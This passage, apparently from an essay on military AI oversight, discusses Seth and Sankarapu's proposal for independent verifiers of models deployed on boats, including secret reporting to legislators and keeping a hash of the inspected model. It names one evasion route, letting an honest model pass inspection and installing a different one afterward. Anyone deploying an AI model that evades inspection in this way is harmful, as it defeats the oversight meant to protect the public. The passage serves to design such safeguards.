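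Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to publish their results whatever they find. Publishing everything about a weapon would help the enemy, but the inspectors could report in secret to legislators from more than one party. They should also keep their own copy of the inspected model's hash and be able to check it against the models on the boats. Otherwise, a faction could let an honest model pass the inspection and install a different one afterward.
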